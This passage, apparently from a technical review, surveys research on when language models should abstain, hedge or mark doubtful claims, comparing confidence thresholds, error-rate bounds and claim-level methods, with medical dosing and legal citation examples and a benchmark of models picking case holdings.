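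In theory, the two models would decline the same problems if the stated confidence were exact and both gave the same answers. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because an RLCR model has to learn the whole scale of confidence, while a fixed-penalty model only has to learn which side of one threshold a problem falls on. Errors in confidence near the threshold also matter more when the penalty is high.

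Part of the gap at λ = 10 comes from the choice of threshold. Raising it from 83% to 91% withheld about 41 more answers per hundred problems, of which 38 were right and 3 were wrong. At 92% accuracy, those answers were just reliable enough to be worth giving at λ = 10. With the threshold left at 83%, RLCR would have scored 22.9 points instead of 16.7, and the fixed-penalty model's lead would have been about 12 points instead of 18.6. A developer who tuned the threshold on held-out problems would probably have noticed that the lower one scored better.

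The rest of the gap comes from the confidence score. Moving the threshold from 83% to 91% nearly halved RLCR's coverage but lowered its selective risk only from 6.7% to 5.7%. The fixed-penalty model answered 66% of the problems with a selective risk of 4.2%. Among the answers RLCR was most confident about, its stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and no threshold can correct that.

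The results for thresholds of 67% and 83% are almost identical, so the model must rarely have stated a confidence between them. Software can set the threshold anywhere, but with this model some changes would have almost no effect and others would withhold nearly half the answers.

### Comparing methods at equal coverage

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* reaches a more favourable conclusion about thresholds. Zhang and colleagues first train a model only to answer correctly, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then compute a confidence score for each answer and set the threshold so that the model answers exactly as many questions as a model trained to abstain. This lets them compare the two models' selective risk fairly.

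The scores tested besides token probability included semantic entropy and a probe. For semantic entropy, the model answers the same question ten more times and a program groups the answers by meaning. The more their meanings differ, the lower the confidence. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of its response and predicts whether the answer is right. Training the probe requires labelled answers, but using it afterwards adds almost no computation.

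The table shows selective risk averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. The competing methods are R-Tuning, the three-way reward from *TruthRL*, and UCPO, which adjusts the incentive to abstain during training.

| Model trained to abstain | Its selective risk | Starting model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
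| TruthRL, λ = 1 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, λ = 3 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Thresholds clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but their lead over TruthRL was much smaller. The accuracy-trained model with a probe did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. Almost all of this advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the two older models, its risk was 0.3 points higher.

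Adding a threshold to the starting model was not enough to beat TruthRL. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of withholding wrong answers from the effect of getting more answers right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. If training also corrects a net 5 of the remaining wrong answers, the selective risk falls to 16% (11 errors in 70 answers), although the choice of questions to decline is no better.

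TruthRL improved on the starting model by answering more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training can also achieve. Its choice of which questions to decline was about as good as semantic entropy's and much better than token probability's. On average, the starting model would have answered incorrectly 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% when the same number were chosen by semantic entropy and 59.5% when they were chosen by token probability.

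Accuracy training can also make a confidence score less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, it made token probability and semantic entropy considerably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on two of the three question sets. A probe refitted after training held up much better. A hospital should therefore refit the probe and reset the threshold each time it updates its model.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

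Mohamadi and colleagues tested models on mathematics, where a model can partly judge its answer by checking the steps. Zhang and colleagues tested models on recalling facts without access to documents. Answering a nurse's question about a standard dose is closer to factual recall, while calculating a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function is closer to mathematics.

The two comparisons also used different confidence scores. The mathematics comparison used the confidence the model stated in its reply and took the threshold directly from the formula. Zhang and colleagues used probes and semantic entropy. Because they matched coverage, poor calibration did no harm as long as the scores ranked the answers well. Nobody seems to have compared a probe with fixed-penalty models on mathematics, which would show how much of the 18.6-point lead a better score could remove.

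The highest penalty Zhang and colleagues tested was equivalent to λ = 3. In mathematics, the fixed-penalty models led by only about 4 points at penalties up to 5, and the large gap appeared at a penalty of 10. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about the high penalties that a hospital might need for doses.

The two teams also disagree about whether the penalty controls coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, equivalent to penalties from 0.33 to 3, and its coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. In Mohamadi and colleagues' medical experiment, raising λ from 1 to 2 more than halved coverage. The training method may explain much of this difference, because TruthRL, unlike Mohamadi and colleagues' method, divides each group's rewards by their spread.

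An accuracy-trained model with a probe is the better starting point for a developer who needs several levels of caution at moderate penalties, because it needs only one training run and gives full control over coverage. At high penalties, a fixed-penalty model is worth training as a comparison. A probe can also be added to a fixed-penalty model. When Zhang and colleagues added one to a TruthRL model, the combination sometimes beat their own method at low coverage. But the probe can't recover an answer that the model never gave, so the training penalty sets the maximum coverage.

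### Token probability in medicine

The confidence that many medical chatbots state when asked is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models available in 2024 on 2,522 American medical licensing questions, each to be answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, including one that got only 56.5% of the questions right.

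Token probability, here the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all nine models. The AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability and from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

| Model | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: token probability | Right above the best threshold: stated confidence | Right above the best threshold: token probability |
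|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 61% | 73% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 58% | 82% |

GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right. With the best threshold on token probability, it would have answered about 72% of them and got 98% of those right. Answering fewer questions more accurately is useful for a hospital, but Bentegeac and colleagues picked the threshold on the same questions, so the result looks slightly better than it would on new ones.

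The best threshold for GPT-4o rounds to 100%, so a developer should choose the threshold using held-out questions instead of applying the formula's 83.3% for λ = 5 to the raw probability. Token probability also worked less well for small models on Chinese-language licensing questions from mainland China, where the AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These models chose a letter without reasoning first. Damani and colleagues point out that a model that reasons before answering has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes it, so the final words can have a very high probability even when the answer is wrong. In free text, different wordings of the same answer also split the probability. These effects may explain why token probability did so much worse than semantic entropy in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, which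 kept Claude and Gemini out of the medical study. A hospital that uses such a model can still measure how often repeated answers agree.

### From a threshold to a limit on errors

A threshold may give few errors on held-out questions by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026) allow for this in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* by calculating an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, a method they call confidence-interval calibration. The user sets a limit, such as 5% of answers wrong, and the program picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the bound within the limit.

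They use two formulas for the bound. The simpler one, Hoeffding's, is

observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

where n is the number of held-out questions the model answered and γ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The other, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the true error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors is exactly γ. It takes a computer to calculate but is usually tighter when errors are rare.

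Suppose a hospital tests a single threshold. The model answers 400 held-out questions and gets 12 wrong, an error rate of 3%. With γ = 5%, Hoeffding's bound is 9.1% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 4.8%. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of future answers will be wrong.

If the hospital had tried ten thresholds, one might have passed by luck. Dividing γ by ten corrects for this, but raises the Clopper–Pearson bound to about 6%, so the threshold no longer passes. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for this corrected version, with thresholds chosen in advance. In their experiments, they omit the correction and take the thresholds from the held-out questions, so the proof does not fully cover those experiments.

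In those experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered 94% of TriviaQA questions with a limit of 10% and 72% with a limit of 5%. For Vicuna-7B, an older model, the program found a threshold that met the 5% limit in only one of 100 random splits of the data. When it finds none, it reports that the limit is unattainable, which is more useful than returning a threshold that only appears to meet the limit.

The bound covers only what the grader counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou accepted a TriviaQA answer if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. A similar check might accept "50 mg" when the right dose is 5 mg, in which case the guarantee would do little to protect patients from dosing errors.

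A limit on the error rate is also different from a penalty for each error. Suppose a model gives 300 answers that are each 99% likely to be right and 60 that are each 75% likely to be right. It should make about 18 errors in 360 answers, or 5%. A 5% limit would allow all 360, but with λ = 5 the model should withhold the 60 doubtful ones. A hospital that cares about each patient's risk may therefore want a minimum confidence as well as a limit on the error rate.

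Such bounds also work for fixed-penalty models. The hospital measures the model's errors on held-out questions and calculates one bound, without correcting for multiple thresholds. But if the bound is too high, the developer has to train another model or add a confidence score.

### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that future questions and the held-out ones are drawn at random from the same pool. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. Their version of conformal risk control also applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to held-out questions. They set a 10% error limit using school science questions, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones, then tested on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the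 limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%.

Changing the prompt did even more damage. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked it to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, 20.3% of its answers were wrong, about twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Even when the mix of questions stayed the same, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, more than the 5% the method should allow. Salem and colleagues attribute this to having only about 586 held-out questions. Chance variation in the test questions and trying 100 thresholds without a correction probably also contributed.

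A single limit on the overall error rate can also hide a dangerously high error rate in one specialty. Suppose a model gets 2% of 800 answers about adult medicine wrong and 20% of 100 answers about children's doses wrong. It makes 36 errors in 900 answers, or 4%, which meets a 5% limit even though a children's ward would get a wrong dose answer one time in five.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the test with more hard questions, setting one for each difficulty level kept Qwen3-4B and Llama within the limit in every trial. Salem and colleagues' full method arranges the groups in a hierarchy and tries the threshold for the most specific group first. If that group has too little data or the answer doesn't pass, the method tries the threshold for the wider group. It also divides γ by the number of groups, so that all the limits hold at the same time with 95% confidence.

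This protection reduces coverage. With no change in the mix of questions, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of them under a single threshold and 48% under the hierarchy, while Llama's coverage fell from 70% to 48%. These are small models, and the questions were grouped by difficulty, so a hospital would need to measure the loss of coverage for its own specialties.

*CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the risk level for each question. The system can give one answer, a set of possible answers or none, and it met its target of including the right answer 90% of the time. A set of possible diagnoses could help a doctor, but a hospital would find a learned risk level harder to explain than a fixed limit for each specialty.

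Certifying a fixed limit on the error rate takes many labelled questions. To certify a 5% limit for one group with 95% confidence, a hospital needs at least 59 answers with no errors. To certify it for ten specialties at once, the hospital needs at least 104 error-free answers in each, and more if the model makes any mistakes.

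## Hedging part of an answer instead of declining all of it

A model can reasonably either answer or decline a question that has one answer, such as a dose or a section number. But a legal memo or an explanation of a treatment makes many claims, and the model may be sure of most of them and unsure of a few. Hedging lets it treat each claim separately. In Das and colleagues' test, a fifth of the best system's data protection answers contained at least one unsupported claim. For every 100 answers, declining those 20 would have removed 27 unsupported claims but also withheld roughly 330 supported ones.

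### One reply, five claims

Suppose the ward nurse asks how to give trimethoprim, an antibiotic, to a patient with poor kidney function who also takes ramipril for high blood pressure. The model's reply makes five claims, shown here with invented confidences:

1. The kidneys clear most of the drug (98%).
2. The usual dose is 200 mg twice a day (96%).
3. Halve this patient's dose after three days (75%).
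4. The drug can raise potassium, especially alongside ramipril (95%).
5. Check the patient's potassium on day four (60%).

If errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that all five claims are right. The table shows what each method does with the reply at confidence thresholds of 70% and 90%, which correspond to losing 2.3 and 9 points for each wrong claim. It assumes the model is sure enough of the vaguer versions to state them.

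| Method | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in full or decline | Declines | Declines |
| Remove every claim below the threshold | Removes 5 | Removes 3 and 5 |
| Remove the least certain claims until the average confidence meets the target | Removes nothing | Removes 5 |
| Make doubtful claims vaguer | 5 becomes "Check potassium during the course" | 3 becomes "This patient may need a lower dose", and 5 becomes "This patient may need blood tests" |
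| Mark doubtful claims | Marks 5 | Marks 3 and 5 |
| Stop at the first doubtful claim | Gives 1 to 4, then "Unsure from here" | Gives 1 and 2, then "Unsure from here" |

The two removal rules differ because safe claims can make up for a risky one in an average, as they can under a limit on the overall error rate. Without claim 5, the average confidence is 91%, so the reply meets a 90% target even though the model's confidence in the dosing instruction is only 75%.

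### Removing the least certain claims

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to follow a target for the whole reply. The user adds a percentage to the request, and at least that share of the claims in the reply should be right. They built the training examples from biographies:

1. Mistral 7B, a small open model, writes a biography, and GPT-4 splits it into single facts.
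2. Mistral judges whether each fact is true. The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence in that fact.
3. A program removes the least certain facts, one at a time, until the share of the remaining facts supported by Wikipedia reaches the target.
4. GPT-4 joins these facts into a paragraph for the model to imitate.

Repeating this for ten targets, from 10% to 100%, produced 3,302 training examples. The researchers then asked for biographies of 183 other people and measured how many of the biographies met the target.

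| Target | No target in the prompt | Target in the prompt, no training | Target in the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Stating a target did not help an untrained model, just as stating a penalty had little effect in most of the experiments on whole answers. Training helped, but only 23.6% of the biographies met the 100% target. The rest each contained at least one claim that Wikipedia did not support.

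A biography with no errors also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% accuracy would have got it more often by asking for 100% (at least 23.6% of the time) than by asking for 90% (12.6%). Average accuracy rose with the requested percentage, so the number works as a rough caution setting, but it does not reliably produce the accuracy requested.

Gong and colleagues measured information by counting the facts in each biography. At the same accuracy, the trained model gave slightly more facts than the untrained one. They tested only one small model on one kind of text, so a current model might do much better, and a treatment explanation might be harder or easier than a biography.

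### Making a claim vaguer

A model may have low confidence that someone was born in London but high confidence that they were born in England. Removing the claim would lose the country as well as the city. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with a less specific one and needs no extra training. The model splits its reply into claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the reply as continuous text.

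To measure how much information survives, they count how many people or things a claim could describe. The information in a claim is

1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39 for information because it fits fewer people, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while removing the claim keeps none.

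Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subjects. They combined error rates at different levels of retained information into one measure. Selective abstraction lowered this measure by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions, compared with removing claims. The largest reduction was 36%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on biographies.

Selective abstraction did only slightly better than letting the model reword each doubtful claim freely, without a rated series of versions. Its measure of error was 7% to 8% lower on average. Asking the model to revise its whole reply at once was clearly worse. When this method kept the same amount of information, its error rate was about 11 percentage points higher on biographies and 4 points higher on the other questions. A developer who wants a simple version should therefore keep the step that splits the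 reply into claims.

The confidence scores came from asking the model how confident it was, which worked better here than using token probability. Bentegeac and colleagues found the opposite on medical exam questions. The newer models may explain some of the difference, and so may having each model rate all the claims in a reply together. A hospital would have to compare the two methods on its own questions.

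Human and AI judges generally preferred the revised replies to the originals. However, the information measure does not capture what a particular reader needs. "This patient may need a lower dose" is useful if it leads a nurse to call the pharmacist, but she cannot work out the dose from it. Goren and colleagues accept that medical and legal uses need their own measures of risk and information.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, build vaguer claims from repeated answers instead of stated confidence. A small Llama model answers the same question 100 times, and GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, GPT-4o adds the most similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the 100. It then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and none of the others. Raising the share makes the claim vaguer. For a question about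 where Pepi Litman was born, "Kyiv" first became a major cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine", and then a major cultural centre anywhere in Ukraine.

The developer chooses the share using held-out questions and a statistical limit on errors, much like a threshold for whole answers. On SimpleQA, the small model's answers were right more often than GPT-4o's, which scored 38.2%. But the grader accepted any vague claim consistent with the answer key, so a model could score 100% with answers as vague as "she was born somewhere". By the researchers' measure, answers became steadily less informative as their accuracy rose.

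The vaguer claims did not always match the answers they were meant to cover. For 53 of the claims, a person listed every sampled answer that fitted. About 19% of the listed answers were outside the intended group, and the lists missed 9% of the answers in that group. If all 100 samples give the same wrong dose, the claim will state that dose instead of becoming vaguer.

Sampling 100 answers for every claim in a memo would take a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues therefore used 3,770 of the rewritten claims to train a model that makes a claim vaguer in one step. The user states the required confidence in words, from "guess" to "certain". The trained versions followed these levels on biographies better than the untrained model did.

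### Marking doubtful steps

In a dose calculation, each step uses the result of the one before, so removing a doubtful step leaves a gap. Wu and colleagues instead keep the whole solution. Their model writes a confidence score and a short reason for each step, and software highlights every step that scores below the user's threshold.

The training data gives only the final answer to each problem, so nobody has to label the steps. A program combines the scores the model gives each step into one score for the whole solution, then rewards the model when that score is accurate. Wu and colleagues compared multiplying the step scores with taking the lowest one. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a score of 80%. The product is about 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution, so training does little to correct the overconfident steps. If the lowest score counts instead, the model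 has to give some step 11% to get the same result, which encourages it to find the weakest step.

Training with the lowest step score worked better than training with the product on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A right step had a higher score than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 74% when training used the product, 62% before training, and 72% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the trained model was small, and only 54% of its steps were right, compared with 89% of Gemini's. Its step scores also differed from its accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, so many wrong steps would go unmarked at a low threshold.

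This way of training needs a final answer that a program can check. The five claims about trimethoprim do not lead to such an answer, and neither do many legal memos. A developer would have to get experts to label individual claims, or hope that the skill carries over from mathematics.

### Stopping where the doubt begins

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* treats medical explanations as chains of steps, like mathematical solutions, so its training replies stop at the first error. In the trimethoprim reply, stopping before claim 3 would also remove the potassium warning, even though the model is 95% sure of the warning, which does not depend on the dose.

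A variant of HALT keeps the complete reply but marks the first wrong part and everything after it as uncertain. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B this way on mathematics, medicine and coding, with the caution setting α at 0.6. Leaving out the marked parts improved accuracy about as much as using the version that stops. The full replies, including the marked parts, were about as complete as those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model. A lawyer could use the parts marked uncertain as a list of points to check.

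People may also dislike replies that stop early. An AI judge compared HALT's replies with those of the original model. Excluding ties, it chose HALT's 66% of the time for biographies but only 45% for medicine. A hospital might still prefer the shorter replies if they contain fewer dosing errors.

### Adding a condition

At a threshold of 90%, removing doubtful claims leaves the nurse with the usual dose and no mention of a reduction. Each remaining claim is probably right, but a nurse who followed the reply could give the patient too much of the drug, so declining would have been safer. A legal memo has the same problem if it states a rule and leaves out an exception that applies to the client.

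A developer can avoid this by treating some claims as inseparable, so that removing the dose reduction also removes the usual dose. Another option is to limit the claim: "The usual dose is 200 mg twice a day if the patient's kidneys work normally."

Kan (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes a system that can add such conditions. It checks the retrieved documents for phrases that signal support for each claim, contradiction or a limitation. It then states the claim, states it with a condition, withholds it or reports a conflict in the evidence. Its rules vary by type of question. For example, claims about use in pregnancy more often need a condition, while claims about dangerous drug combinations more often need a warning. The rules are fixed, so users cannot adjust the system's caution with a single number.

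On 319 test questions, the system kept 99.7% of the usable claims and stated no unsupported critical claims. It chose the right kind of reply (full, partial, conflicting or none) for 90% of the questions. A version that used the same thresholds for every type of question also stated no unsupported critical claims, but it chose the right kind of reply for only 55% of them.

These results are less impressive than they look because a program created the labels that define a supported claim. Reviewers checked 100 of the labels against official sources and agreed with 73. Of the 27 disagreements, 22 were about whether a claim needed a condition, which is the decision the system is supposed to improve.

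A much simpler method also chose the right kind of reply more often than the full system. It ignored the evidence and picked the most common kind for each combination of source and question type, and it was right 93% of the time. The full system's rate fell to 77% on questions with new sources and new evidence. Kan does not claim that the results establish clinical safety. Attaching conditions to an answer is a sensible way to keep an omission from misleading the reader, but a hospital would need pharmacists to label the test questions before relying on a system like this.

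### Blanket disclaimers

Many chatbots warn users that they can make mistakes. If 80% of a model's answers are right and every answer carries the same warning, the warning does not help users find the other 20%. It gives them as much reason to doubt a right claim as a wrong one. A general warning may still make people more careful overall. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

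The wording of a hedge matters too. In another study they cite, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while "there is an uncertainty, but..." had a weaker effect. Developers who train a model to hedge should therefore test the exact phrases the model will use.

Developers also can't rely on models to hedge when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient may therefore learn less about the uncertainty than a calm one.

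### How readers respond to marked claims

Hedging the wrong parts of an answer can make people less likely to accept them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong statements when these had no hedge, but 34% when the researchers hedged exactly the wrong statements. Acceptance of right statements fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance.

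No real system can identify exactly which of its statements are wrong. When the system in this study itself chose where to hedge, people's acceptance of the errors it missed rose from 56% to 62%. A plausible reason for this small increase is that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text, a risk described in *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages. The paper also notes that methods based on repeated answers are least likely to mark confident errors.

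Such confident errors are easy to find in law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict on each, with a confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave 19 wrong verdicts with a confidence of at least 9, Perplexity gave 9 and ChatGPT gave 4. A tool that marked only verdicts with a confidence below 9 would have missed all of these. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

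Villavicencio and colleagues tested different ways of marking uncertainty in AI replies to medical questions. Each of their 192 participants answered eight difficult questions with the help of prepared AI replies, half of which were wrong. Participants could also search the web or follow links. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

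Participants who saw shaded words, the most detailed display, agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. Those who saw a score for each step did less outside checking, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead. Scores for steps and for whole replies also made participants less confident in their own answers. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

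This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that highlighting will make a doubtful medical reply safe to show. However, the displays differed in more than detail. The shading used token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model, and the step scores appeared in an interactive diagram. The researchers also did not select replies with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods give users. Better-placed marks might have helped more, as they did in the study with perfectly placed hedges.

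Readers can also notice unintended signs of error. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Several of the methods above end with a model rewriting the remaining claims as a smooth paragraph. This could remove inconsistencies that would have warned the reader, so a developer should compare the rewritten text with a plain list of claims.

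There is little direct evidence on how clinicians respond to hedged claims. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* warns that a well-written answer can make a difficult case seem settled, but also that a surgeon who dismisses a correct recommendation loses a useful second opinion. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany said they still preferred to ask experienced colleagues when they were very uncertain. For them, a hedge that names the doubtful claim and suggests whom to ask may be more useful than a percentage.

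No one seems to have published an experiment on how practising lawyers respond to hedges. The closest evidence is a survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues. Students rated how often they checked citations, and the average was 4.2 out of 5 among those who had come across fabricated citations several times and 2.8 among those who never had. Bad experiences may make people check more, but students who check more will also find more fabrications.

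## Testing a model before medical or legal use

A hospital or law firm can't assume that a model will behave on its own questions as it did in published experiments. It needs its own test, run with the prompt, documents and settings that its staff will use. The test has seven steps:

1. Put each question to the model and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Decide beforehand how to count hedged replies.
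2. Score the counts under several penalties, such as λ = 1, 5 and 20. If abstaining costs nothing, a model that scores below 0 at the penalty that reflects the real harm is worse than no model.
3. Ask for a best guess on every declined question. The right guesses are false abstentions, and their share of the declined questions should be below the confidence threshold.
4. Remove the right answer, or a fact needed to find it, from some of the questions, and count how often the model answers anyway.
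5. Change the wording, the order of the options and the invitation to abstain, and count how many replies change.
6. Repeat the test on kinds of question that played no part in training the model or setting its threshold.
7. Pass the declined questions to whoever will deal with them in practice, and count the errors there too.

Two hundred questions of each kind are enough for a rough first estimate. If a model answers 30% of 200 unanswerable questions, its true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. The tester needs more than 500 such questions to distinguish a model with a 30% rate from one with a 38% rate.

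The fourth step can mislead if the model never knew the answer, because it may then reject all the options for the wrong reason. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) therefore reports separate results for questions that the model consistently answered correctly before the right option was removed. If the model then picks another option, ignorance of the answer can't explain the mistake.

### Legal questions with the right holding removed

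Lawyers often need to know whether a case supports a point, and sometimes none of the cases they have found does. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case but leaves out its holding (what the case decided), and the model picks the missing holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it correct in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the right holding with a similar one from another case.

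Demir tested six ordinary language models and four decision models. A decision model gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from his results and cover all 5,314 items.

| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when the right one was listed | Wrong citations per 100 items | Needless abstentions per 100 items |
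|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18.1 | 18.0 |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 19.9 | 6.5 |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 25.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35.3 | 6.5 |
| *Ordinary language models* | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 18.7 | 2.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34.4 | 4.8 |
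| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 37.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 41.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48.5 | 1.4 |

Accuracy on the original test is a poor predictor of these errors. Gemini and pplx-decider both scored about 88%, but when none of the listed holdings was right, Gemini still picked one 38% of the time and pplx-decider did so 57% of the time.

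The ordinary models were mostly small, cheap ones run at low reasoning settings, so a firm using a larger model may see fewer errors. Asking for a confidence score would not have been enough to catch the errors. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's confidence scores averaged 91% when it picked a holding even though none of those offered was right.

Demir's test covers only one way that legal authority can be missing. A case may also be overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist, so a firm should include questions about such cases in its own test.

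### The error cost at which caution pays

Jev was the least likely to pick a holding when none was correct, but it also declined to answer about a quarter of the items that had a correct holding. Whether that is acceptable depends on k, which is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review.

Jev gave about 129 fewer wrong citations than Gemini on the 1,670 items without a right holding, but caused about 802 more needless reviews on the other 3,644. Jev therefore seems preferable when k is above about 6.

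But they leave out the wrong citations the models gave when the right holding was on the list. Jev picked a different holding in about 13% of those items, and Gemini in about 10%. Over the whole test, Jev therefore gave only about 31 fewer wrong citations than Gemini, and the break-even value of k rises to about 26. This value is approximate because it depends on a small difference between rounded percentages.

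If wrong citations are that costly, a firm shouldn't rely on either model. If a lawyer instead checks every item and makes no mistakes, the firm pays for 3,644 needless reviews but has no wrong citations. This costs less than using Gemini once k exceeds about 3.5, and less than using Jev once k exceeds about 2.8. So Jev, at its standard setting, is not the best of the three choices at any value of k.

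The comparison also depends on how often the right authority is missing, which was 31% of the time in this test. If that figure were below about 26%, Jev would give more wrong citations than Gemini, as well as more needless reviews. A firm should estimate the figure from its own research before choosing a model because it is cautious.

A firm can adjust a decision model by setting a threshold on the probability it assigns to "none of these". When Demir matched the models' rates of needless abstention, pplx-decider and d1-ultra each identified more of the items with no correct holding than any ordinary model except Gemini. At Gemini's rate of 4.2%, Gemini identified 62.2% of these items and pplx-decider 57.7%. Matching the rates is fairer than comparing each model at its standard setting, for the same reason that selective risk should be compared at equal coverage.

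### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider picked the same option, and sending the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per hundred items, while needless reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7. Adding pplx-decider raised the cost of running Gemini by about 1%.

The table shows the total penalty per hundred items, counting a needless review as 1 and a wrong citation as k. Jev's figures come from all the items, while those for Gemini and the pair come from the 70% that Demir kept for testing combinations of models.

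| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 21 | 95 | 187 |
| Jev alone | 36 | 109 | 199 |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 22 | 60 | 107 |
| A lawyer checks every item | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The pair costs less than Gemini alone when k is above about 1.1, and less than checking everything when k is below about 6. The firm in the earlier example, whose lawyer catches 19 of every 20 wrong citations, falls in that range with a k of 5. Demir found that at k = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to review and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

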